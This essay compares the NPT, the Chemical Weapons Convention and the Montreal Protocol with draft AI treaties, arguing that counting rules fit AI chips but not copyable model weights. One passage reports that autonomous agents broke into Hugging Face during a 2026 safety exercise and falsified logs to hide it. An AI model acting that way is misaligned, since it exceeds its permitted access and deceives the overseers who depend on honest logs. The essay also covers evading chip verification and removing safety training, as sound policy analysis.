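# Why treaties built for uranium, chemicals and CFCs do not fit copyable AI models

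## AI models, AI chips and the treaties that drafters copy

Several groups have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful artificial intelligence (AI) becomes and who may build it. They drew on existing agreements, chiefly the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and some of their provisions resemble those of the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer. All of these agreements control physical substances. Inspectors can weigh uranium, swab a wall for traces of nerve agent and check a factory's output of refrigerant against its books. An AI model is a computer file. Anyone who holds it can copy it, the copy works as well as the original, and neither gives off radiation. It is unclear which borrowed provisions still work when the controlled item is a file, and which work better when they name the specialised chips that produce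 and run it.

### Models, weights and chips

Modern AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of it acts on the next. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That paper, which contains one of the draft treaties discussed below, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. Software, not an engineer, sets the weights. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the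 wanted one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this billions of times.

Developers first give a model general training, called pre-training, in which the network processes an enormous body of text, often with images and computer code, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Post-training is any training after that. In fine-tuning, developers give the model chosen examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks and reward the successes. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers also use it to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A treaty may define post-training differently. The MIRI draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which puts today's models under a tighter limit than new ones.

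Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to answer what the user typed. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a company that serves millions of users needs a great many chips.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further without repeating the work that produced it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, while others publish it as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Unlike a kilogram of uranium, a weights file is what economists call non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else.

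AI chips, most of them made by Nvidia, carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, and training and inference consist almost entirely of these operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. Chip speed is measured in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues rate at 990 trillion operations per second. They put DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at its full rated speed would need roughly 128 years to do that much work, and a thousand would need about 47 days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so developers fill buildings with thousands of chips. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. The chips need power and cooling, and they are physical objects that a customs officer can handle.

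### The three older treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help others build them. The other parties promise not to acquire them, and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance and agrees the details of inspection with each country separately. Its inspectors visit power plants and research reactors in the states without weapons to check that no nuclear material has moved to a military programme. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, call this work extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and count North Korea as a case where the agency found the violation but could not help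 to reverse it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans all parties from keeping chemical weapons, with no exception for a privileged group. Parties had to declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Ordinary industry is harder to regulate, because many ingredients of nerve agents also go into pesticides, plastics or ink. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how widely legitimate businesses use them, and companies face heavier reporting and more inspections for the dangerous ones. The ban also covers unlisted chemicals, since any toxic chemical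 counts as a weapon if someone makes it for that purpose. A party can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory, though no party did so in the Convention's first twenty-five years.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that break down the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs were once common in consumer goods such as refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Parties agreed to cut the chemicals on a fixed timetable, with later deadlines for developing countries and a fund to help those countries pay. Regulators track the total each country makes, imports and exports rather than each can of gas. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with states outside the Protocol, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations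 eventually did. It also helped that fairly few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were feasible.

### The draft AI treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earlier and shorter-form of the two drafts. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, modelled it on the older agreements and names the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another AI treaty proposal as sources. Its main provision is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the total FLOP used to develop an AI system. States would ban systems that exceeded the limit and would lower it as methods improve.

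Some of the borrowing is nearly word for word. The NPT's preamble refers to the need to "make every effort to avert the danger of such a war", and Miotti's preamble uses the same words with "catastrophe" in place of "war". Article VI of the NPT commits parties to negotiate on the "cessation of the nuclear arms race", and his Article IX does the same for an "artificial intelligence arms race". This borrowing is harmless because a preamble and a promise to negotiate do not depend on what the dangerous thing is made of.

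Miotti's Article II would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the limit. This is the language of a weapons ban, close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its meaning is clear for an artillery shell full of sarin. It is much less clear how a state would show that it no longer possesses a file. Article V would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, much as parties to the Convention declare their chemical plants. This early, brief draft therefore applies the language of older treaties to both AI systems and chips without noting how different they are.

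Scher and colleagues published a longer draft in November 2025, with commentary on almost every article. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, monitor every sizeable set of AI chips and restrict some kinds of AI research. The aim is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

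The preamble of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues follows that of the NPT, first describing the danger and then promising to share the benefits of safe uses. Article I also starts from the NPT, in which the nuclear powers undertake not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to get the bomb. The drafters thought this too weak, because four states got the bomb anyway, outside the treaty or after leaving it, and they hold that even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. Parties to their agreement must therefore also assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries that stay out. The draft's Executive Council, Director-General and challenge inspections all exist under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the chemical council has 41 members and this one would begin with two. States outside the agreement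 would lose access to AI chips, much as the Montreal Protocol cuts off outsiders from buying CFCs.

Scher and colleagues argue that these precedents show governments can agree to a given kind of mechanism and operate it, but not that the mechanism will work for AI. For that, they rely on separate arguments, most of them about chips.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, both proposed an international AI agency similar to the IAEA. Writing for the London institute Chatham House that June, Afina and Lewis argued that IAEA-style inspections would not work for AI. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces so distinctive that a routine inspection can expose a secret programme. AI is software with thousands of uses, and the spread of open models makes it even harder to contain.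 Afina and Lewis preferred other precedents, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for approving products and the UN's climate panel for gathering evidence.

The point about traces looks right for weights. But Afina and Lewis also acknowledge that training can require very powerful supercomputers, and they don't consider whether inspectors could monitor those machines.

They also complained that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI and that talk of one distracted from harms already under way. This complaint has held up less well. VOA, the US broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide it. The incident was far from an extinction event, but it means that loss of control over AI systems is no longer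 purely hypothetical.

AI has still had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in their *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI and the A-bomb*, think this matters a good deal because nuclear governance was a response to a catastrophe that had already happened. They are more willing than Afina and Lewis to accept part of the comparison. Both technologies need scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. Klyman and Piliero say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing for AI. They argue that the similarity ends once the product exists. Moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border attracts attention, but a developer who releases a model openly can do almost nothing afterwards to stop it spreading, and others can cheaply remove its safety training by fine-tuning.

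Klyman and Piliero also find that AI has no equivalent of the line between civilian and military nuclear work. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas a model that helps a chemist find a drug might help someone else make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is a little less sharp than they suggest, because the centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material if they enrich the uranium for longer. This is one reason the IAEA pays so much attention to enrichment plants. Still, inspectors can sample uranium and measure its enrichment, and there is no equally simple measurement for a model.

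*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear comparison most thoroughly, arguing that even chips are a poor stand-in for uranium. It describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Chips seem to meet that condition at present. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. But smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the chips people already have.

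All of that is evidence that chip controls leak and weaken over time, but it is weaker evidence that they differ in kind from nuclear controls. Uranium ore is not especially rare, but few states have the plants to enrich it. Nuclear control therefore also depends on restricting difficult industrial equipment that a determined government can eventually build, as Pakistan and North Korea did. The NPT system has made this slow and visible, and a chip regime could be worth having if it did the same. Whether it could depends on how quickly chips spread and how fast the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

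The same commentary raises what is probably the central disagreement between the critics and the MIRI drafters. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. The commentators argue that the value of AI rises by degrees, as with engines or electricity, so there is no single acquisition to prevent. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception and give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues are concerned entirely with that exception. Someone who expects AI to improve by degrees and stay manageable will see little point in a treaty built around preventing one event, and better inspection clauses will not change that person's mind.

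*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and records both the objections to the analogy and the uses that survive them. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help people describe precisely how an AI rivalry differs from the Cold War one. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which by one account in the survey failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. It also provides respectable precedents for proposals that would otherwise sound outlandish. Hatz excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so the review shows how people use the comparison but is weak evidence of how many experts accept it.

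Hatz's defence holds up, but it does not extend to the drafters. As Hatz says, the uses it covers do not require the two technologies to be closely similar. Transferring a policy directly does, and copying a clause into a treaty is a very direct transfer. For this kind of transfer, the works in the survey tend to favour controls on hardware. Baker, who studied nuclear verification, concluded that if inspectors concentrate on chips, the difficulties could shrink to a level they have handled before. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no nuclear parallel.

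### Diplomacy as of late November 2026

No treaty in force limits the training, possession or transfer of AI models. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap models or chips.

The closest thing to a demand for an AI inspectorate is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it. They want companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring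 states together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. A columnist compared this institution to the IAEA in The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), but the passage proposing it, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not mention the agency. The call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

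At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the United States and China set up what the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The obvious model is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which is about the least demanding nuclear-age arrangement to copy. But as the Tribune's columnist observed, the hotline worked because both ends knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and nobody has settled what counts as an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

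Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This rule governs conduct, so countries can adopt it without counting models.

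Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported objections from China's foreign and commerce ministries. Governments already treat chips as something they can ration, but here one country is rationing them against another, which is a poor starting point for joint inspection.

Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. The United States holds the G20 presidency and has narrowed the agenda to economic topics. AI is on the agenda, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026)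 lists it under innovation, in a programme centred on deregulation.

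## How treaties control uranium, chemicals and CFCs

Under each of the treaties on uranium, chemicals and CFCs, officials add up quantities of a substance, compare the total with the records or with a legal limit, and act on the difference. Whether a clause borrowed from these treaties still works for AI depends largely on the accounting behind it. The accounting is strictest for nuclear material.

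### Nuclear material

The IAEA's basic method is material accountancy, which means checking that the measured stock of a substance matches the books. The operator of a plant divides it into areas and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. About once a year the operator also measures everything inside, and inspectors check the figures independently. IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, gives the sum as:

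MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the opening stock, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the closing stock. If a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the operator finds only 108 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

Removals include material that no longer exists. Reactors consume uranium, and half of any plutonium-241 decays in a little over 14 years. Operators record both as nuclear losses. The agency can also stop tracking material once it determines that the material has been consumed, is too dilute for any nuclear use or is practically irrecoverable.

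Nuclear material is easiest to account for at an ordinary power reactor, where fuel comes in solid assemblies that an inspector can count. There the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other result means somebody made a mistake or took something. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas never get exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material always remains in the equipment. Inspectors at these plants need to know how large a gap should concern them.

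The agency uses the significant quantity for this, which is the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The timeliness goals in the last column, which set how quickly inspectors should notice a sudden loss, come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary.

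| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

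Uranium bombs depend on the isotope uranium-235, and uranium is "highly enriched" when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, so a state would need to divert roughly ten tonnes of it to get one "significant quantity", approximately the amount needed for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency's goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion only loosely match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. A state with everything else ready could make the parts from diverted metal well before a monthly inspection found the loss. The agency has since moved towards inspection plans tailored to each state.

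Now take a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and suppose it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. That is a realistic size. Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002), a campaign article, gives it as the most that the plant at Rokkasho in Japan could produce in a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of 1% when such a plant closes its balance:

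8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

The 1% is one standard deviation, so in about a third of years the sum would be off by more than 80 kg even if nothing were stolen. If the agency tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm, the usual maximum in the 2001 glossary, and the errors follow a normal distribution, it could raise an alarm only when the material unaccounted for exceeded about 132 kg. A thief would have to take about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, before an alarm became 90% likely. Taking 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Some critics argue that a competent designer needs less than 8 kg for a bomb.

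Operators can close the balance more often. If the error shrank in proportion, a monthly balance on 667 kg would be uncertain by about 7 kg, slightly less than one significant quantity. More frequent balances help against a sudden theft, but much less against someone who takes a little every month, because an instrument that reads slightly high in January probably still does in June. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras.

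Real balances can look much tidier than this. CNIC, a Japanese group that follows the nuclear industry, lists 737 kg of plutonium in stock at Rokkasho at the start of 2007, 1,880 kg separated during the year and 2,612 kg in stock at the end. That is 5 kg short of the expected 2,617 kg, and the table has entries for waste, nuclear losses and unaccounted material to cover the gap. But this balance starts only at the separation stage, and even a small MUF doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because a theft and a measurement error can cancel out.

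So accountancy at a large plant is fairly imprecise, but it still gives inspectors a figure, an estimate of its possible error, and a fixed quantity to compare the figure with.

### Chemical weapons

Accounting for the weapons themselves is simpler under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the permitted stock is zero. Each party had to declare the type, quantity and location of its weapons within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then checked the inventory. According to the OPCW, inspectors stay on site until the destruction is finished, monitor it on cameras and process screens, and review the plant's records. The state then has 30 days to certify that it has destroyed everything it declared.

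The last declared chemical munition, a rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical agent (OPCW, 2023). Eight states had declared chemical weapons, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The work took 26 years, but it will not have to be repeated. A state that wanted sarin now could not reuse what it had destroyed and would need new ingredients and a working plant.

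The total covers only what states declared. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, pointed out on the same day that four countries had yet to join, that old and abandoned weapons still needed recovering, and that people had recently used toxic chemicals as weapons. Finding a stockpile that a government has hidden is harder than watching it destroy one it has declared.

For chemicals with peaceful uses, the numbers are in the Convention's three lists, which it calls schedules:

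- Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, VX and mustard, along with some of their immediate ingredients. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into ink and can also be turned into mustard. For most of them a plant's duty to declare begins above one tonne a year, but the line is 100 kg for some of the more toxic ones and 1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ.
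- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that factories make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both of which armies used in the First World War. Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year.

The drafters set these thresholds at amounts that would matter to a military programme, without creating excessive paperwork for the chemical industry. Smaller amounts can still be lethal, as about ten milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult. The ban on chemical weapons applies at every quantity.

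### CFCs

The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit who possesses CFCs, only the new supply that enters each country's market in a year, which it calls consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Before adding, officials multiply the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone one tonne destroys compared with one tonne of CFC-11. UNEP's *Article 3*, the Protocol's rules for this calculation as the UN Environment Programme publishes them, has each party do the sum separately for each group of similar substances. UNEP's *Annex A* gives CFC-11 a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, and puts both in the same group. An imaginary country might have these figures for one year:

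| | CFC-11 (weight 1.0) | CFC-113 (weight 0.8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1,000 t | 500 t | 1,400 t |
| Imports | 0 t | 200 t | 160 t |
| Exports | 300 t | 0 t | 300 t |
| Consumption | 700 t | 700 t | 1,260 t |

If the country has to cut its weighted total by 100 tonnes, it can give up 100 tonnes of CFC-11 or 125 tonnes of CFC-113, whichever is cheaper. It cannot make the cut in a different group, so cutting halon-1301, a fire-extinguisher chemical with a weight of 10.0, would not count because it belongs to a separate group of Annex A. UNEP's *Annex C* gives the refrigerant HCFC-22 a weight of 0.055. Each industrialised country's CFC limit was a percentage of its own 1986 level and reached zero in 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 to reach zero.

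Two details in the definitions matter for the comparison with AI. Since 1993, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has not let a party subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating its consumption. If 100 of the 300 exported tonnes had gone to such a country, the consumption figure would be 1,360 tonnes instead of 1,260. A party also subtracts from its production any amount it destroys by an approved method, because that amount cannot reach the ozone layer, and any amount it entirely uses up in making other chemicals.

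### Four properties of the controlled substances

All of these calculations depend on the fact that a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once, which was too obvious to need writing down. They also depend on three other facts about the substances.

**A controlled item is in one place at a time, and people can use it up or destroy it for good.** The equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) makes sense only if a kilogram that leaves one building is no longer there and turns up in another. The IAEA matches shipments against receipts on this basis, and one country's CFC export is another's import. The agency's glossary lists borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection as a known way to hide a theft. The cheat has to borrow because the stolen material is somewhere else, and the lender is short until the borrowed material comes back. The OPCW's count of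 tonnes destroyed is meaningful because the destruction is permanent.

Inspectors can detect the materials these treaties control. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. Plutonium also gives off heat, which inspectors can measure to work out how much is in a sample. Chemists can identify sarin or a CFC from a sample. But inspectors still have to look in the right places, and Baker recounts that the older nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

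**Physics or chemistry fixes the definition of the controlled substance.** Any competent laboratory that measures the share of uranium-235 in a sample will get nearly the same answer. People chose the 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium, but once they had chosen it, there was little left to argue about. The weights for ozone depletion are less firm, since UNEP labels them estimates and says they will be reviewed and revised periodically. But these revisions only correct the estimate for a gas that does not itself change.

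These treaties seem to need the harm that a given quantity can do to stay roughly constant over time, which is a slightly weaker condition than a minimum harmful amount. Nuclear weapons have the clearest minimum, since a gram of plutonium cannot explode and a few kilograms can. Because that minimum does not fall from year to year, the IAEA has used the same 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades. Chemical weapons fit less well because very little VX can kill one person, though an army still needs tonnes. CFCs have no minimum, but their damage grows with the tonnage, so officials can ignore one leaking refrigerator.

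### The central argument

With these properties in hand, the case against copying the older treaties directly, and for copying some of them onto chips, goes as follows.

1. A treaty provision that counts, caps, transfers or destroys an item depends on some or all of the four properties.
2. Uranium, plutonium, chemical agents and CFCs have these properties, though not all to the same degree.
3. Model weights lack all four. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and deleting one copy does nothing to the others. The file gives off no radiation, heat or residue of its own. Its danger lies in what the model can do, and no measurement of the file's size or format reveals that. The computing needed to produce a model of a given ability falls as algorithms improve.
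4. So such a provision will fail, or at least lose most of its force, if drafters simply put weights where the substance used to be.
5. AI chips have some of the properties. Each chip is in one place and can be smashed. Large clusters of them are hard to hide, and engineers can define a chip by its speed. But the number of chips that makes a dangerous model possible isn't fixed.
6. So provisions that need an item with a location and a measurable definition can carry over to chips. Provisions that need a fixed minimum can carry over only if somebody keeps lowering the limit.
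7. Since training and running models takes chips, a rule on chips can limit who makes or runs a dangerous model, but it can't recall weights that are already public.

Drafters should therefore apply the counting provisions to chips and write separate rules on what people may do with models.

The argument applies only to provisions that treat something as a stock or a flow. The NPT's promise not to help other states build a bomb is a rule about conduct, and as worded it applies whether or not the help can be measured.

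A company that has just trained a powerful model may hold the weights on a few guarded servers. The weights then have a location, so the company's security matters a good deal, and someone might object that premise 3 is too strong. But an outsider who finds the file on those servers can't tell whether another copy exists, whereas an inspector who finds all the plutonium that should be in a store knows that none of it is elsewhere.

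The positive case depends mostly on the premise about chips, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. Baker says that making weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb and that design and assembly are relatively simple, so controlling the material deals with most of the problem. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, suggests in Asterisk that computing is the most likely equivalent for AI, because training requires server clusters that outsiders can find and observe. He adds that it is hard to tell whether a cluster is being used for good or ill.

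Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) try to close that gap in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and one of their methods resembles the MUF equation. Inspectors would estimate the total computing a data centre did, for instance from its power use, then subtract the declared workloads they had checked. The remainder would be unaccounted for. The proposal covers only efforts that use thousands of chips for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with this and several other methods, but they note that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. They also expect that cheats could get around the chip-based methods until there is substantial progress.

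## What copying does to limits on possession, transfer and destruction

Model weights are non-rival. If a laboratory in Seoul copies a model from a laboratory in Paris, both can run it at the same time and get equally good answers, whereas a set of fuel rods can heat water in only one power plant at a time.

Commentators in AI Frontiers base their case against chip controls on excludability, which is a separate property from non-rivalry. A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people away from it. Model weights on a company's guarded servers are excludable until the file gets out. But the weights are non-rival from the start, and their non-rivalry is what disrupts treaty accounting, however well the company guards them.

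Copying a large model is quick. Take one with a trillion parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights, and suppose that each takes up one byte:

1 trillion × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB) = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

Real models are now larger than this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters in a file of 1.56 TB. That is a little over half a byte per weight, because developers can round the weights to save space. At full rated speed, which real connections seldom reach, the copying times are:

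| Connection | One-trillion-parameter model (1 TB) | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second, ordinary home broadband | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second, fast fibre | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second, a server link | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second, a data-centre link | 80 seconds | 2 minutes |

Making the original takes far longer than copying it. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, has a trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training it took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-R1, so a thousand H100s would again need about seven weeks.

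### Counting, sending and returning copies

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state keep one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals it covers. If a similar treaty let each state keep three copies of a dangerous model, a company offering the model to the public would break the limit at once, because each group of chips that answers users loads its own copy of the weights and engineers keep backups. A state that did stay at three could make three thousand the next day. The number of copies would also be the wrong thing to limit. Eighty kilograms of plutonium is enough for ten bombs and eight kilograms for one, but ten copies of a model are no more dangerous than one unless someone has ten groups of chips to run them on.

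Material accountancy works even worse for models. Suppose a company starts the year with one copy of a model, receives none and sends one to a licensed partner abroad. The expected closing stock is zero, but inspectors find one copy. The material unaccounted for is therefore −1, and inspectors relying on that figure would investigate the transfer although nobody has broken a rule. Now suppose an employee copies the file onto a portable drive and takes it home. The company started with one copy, recorded no movements and still has one, so the material unaccounted for is zero and the inspectors would miss the theft.

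Copying also makes transfers between countries harder to track. Under the Montreal Protocol, officials can compare an exporter's records with the buyer's because the gas leaves one country and enters the other. A country that exports a model still has the model. Officials could make the records balance only by counting each new copy as production, which would put a nightly backup in the same category as a year of training. Inspectors can detect a secret shipment of uranium at either end because it reduces the sender's stock, but a secret transfer of weights leaves the sender's stock unchanged. A promise not to transfer weights is still meaningful, but other governments lose their usual way of checking whether it has been kept.

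Returning an AI model does not stop the recipient from keeping a copy. A state that supplies reactor fuel can require the buyer to return it after use, and once the shipment has left, the buyer no longer has the plutonium it contains. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) illustrates the difference with a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob the safe without the key and he later returns it, she knows that he will never read what is in it. If she sends him an encrypted file instead, he can return the file but keep a copy, which he can read if he ever gets the key.

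### Proving that a model is gone

A ban on possession, such as the one in Miotti's draft, requires some way for a state to show that it has destroyed what it had. The owner of a single storage device can do this by shredding the drive in front of an inspector. An owner who wants to keep the drive can use proof of secure erasure, which *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes. The inspector fills the device's memory with random data and then has the device compute something from that data.

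Suppose an inspector sends 1 TB of random numbers to a drive that holds exactly 1 TB, then asks the owner for the result of a calculation that needs all of them and that the owner could not have predicted. Random numbers don't compress, so if the owner had secretly kept 100 GB of weights on the drive, 100 GB of the random numbers would not have fit, and the answer would almost certainly be wrong.

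A device can easily defeat a software test of memory erasure by passing the calculation to a second machine, so most earlier designs assumed that it had no such contact (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024, *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*). Bursuc and colleagues designed three versions that they prove secure even when the device has outside help, provided that its link to the helper is relatively slow. This is progress, but only for one device whose capacity the inspector knows. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) states that proof of deletion is impossible in general, though a limited form works if there is a known bound on memory. No such bound is available for a country, because nobody knows how much storage it has.

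A cleverer test will not show whether a company has kept a copy of a model's weights. Suppose two companies each hold the weights of a banned model, and the dishonest one copies the file to a drive in another city. Both then delete their official copies in front of inspectors, answer the same questions and pass the same tests on the same machines. The inspectors could have received the same evidence from either company, so they cannot use it to tell which one is honest. *Proving Erasure* (2019) traces the problem to the fact that nobody can detect the copying of classical information, which is ordinary data as opposed to quantum states. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (October 2026) still takes this as its starting point.

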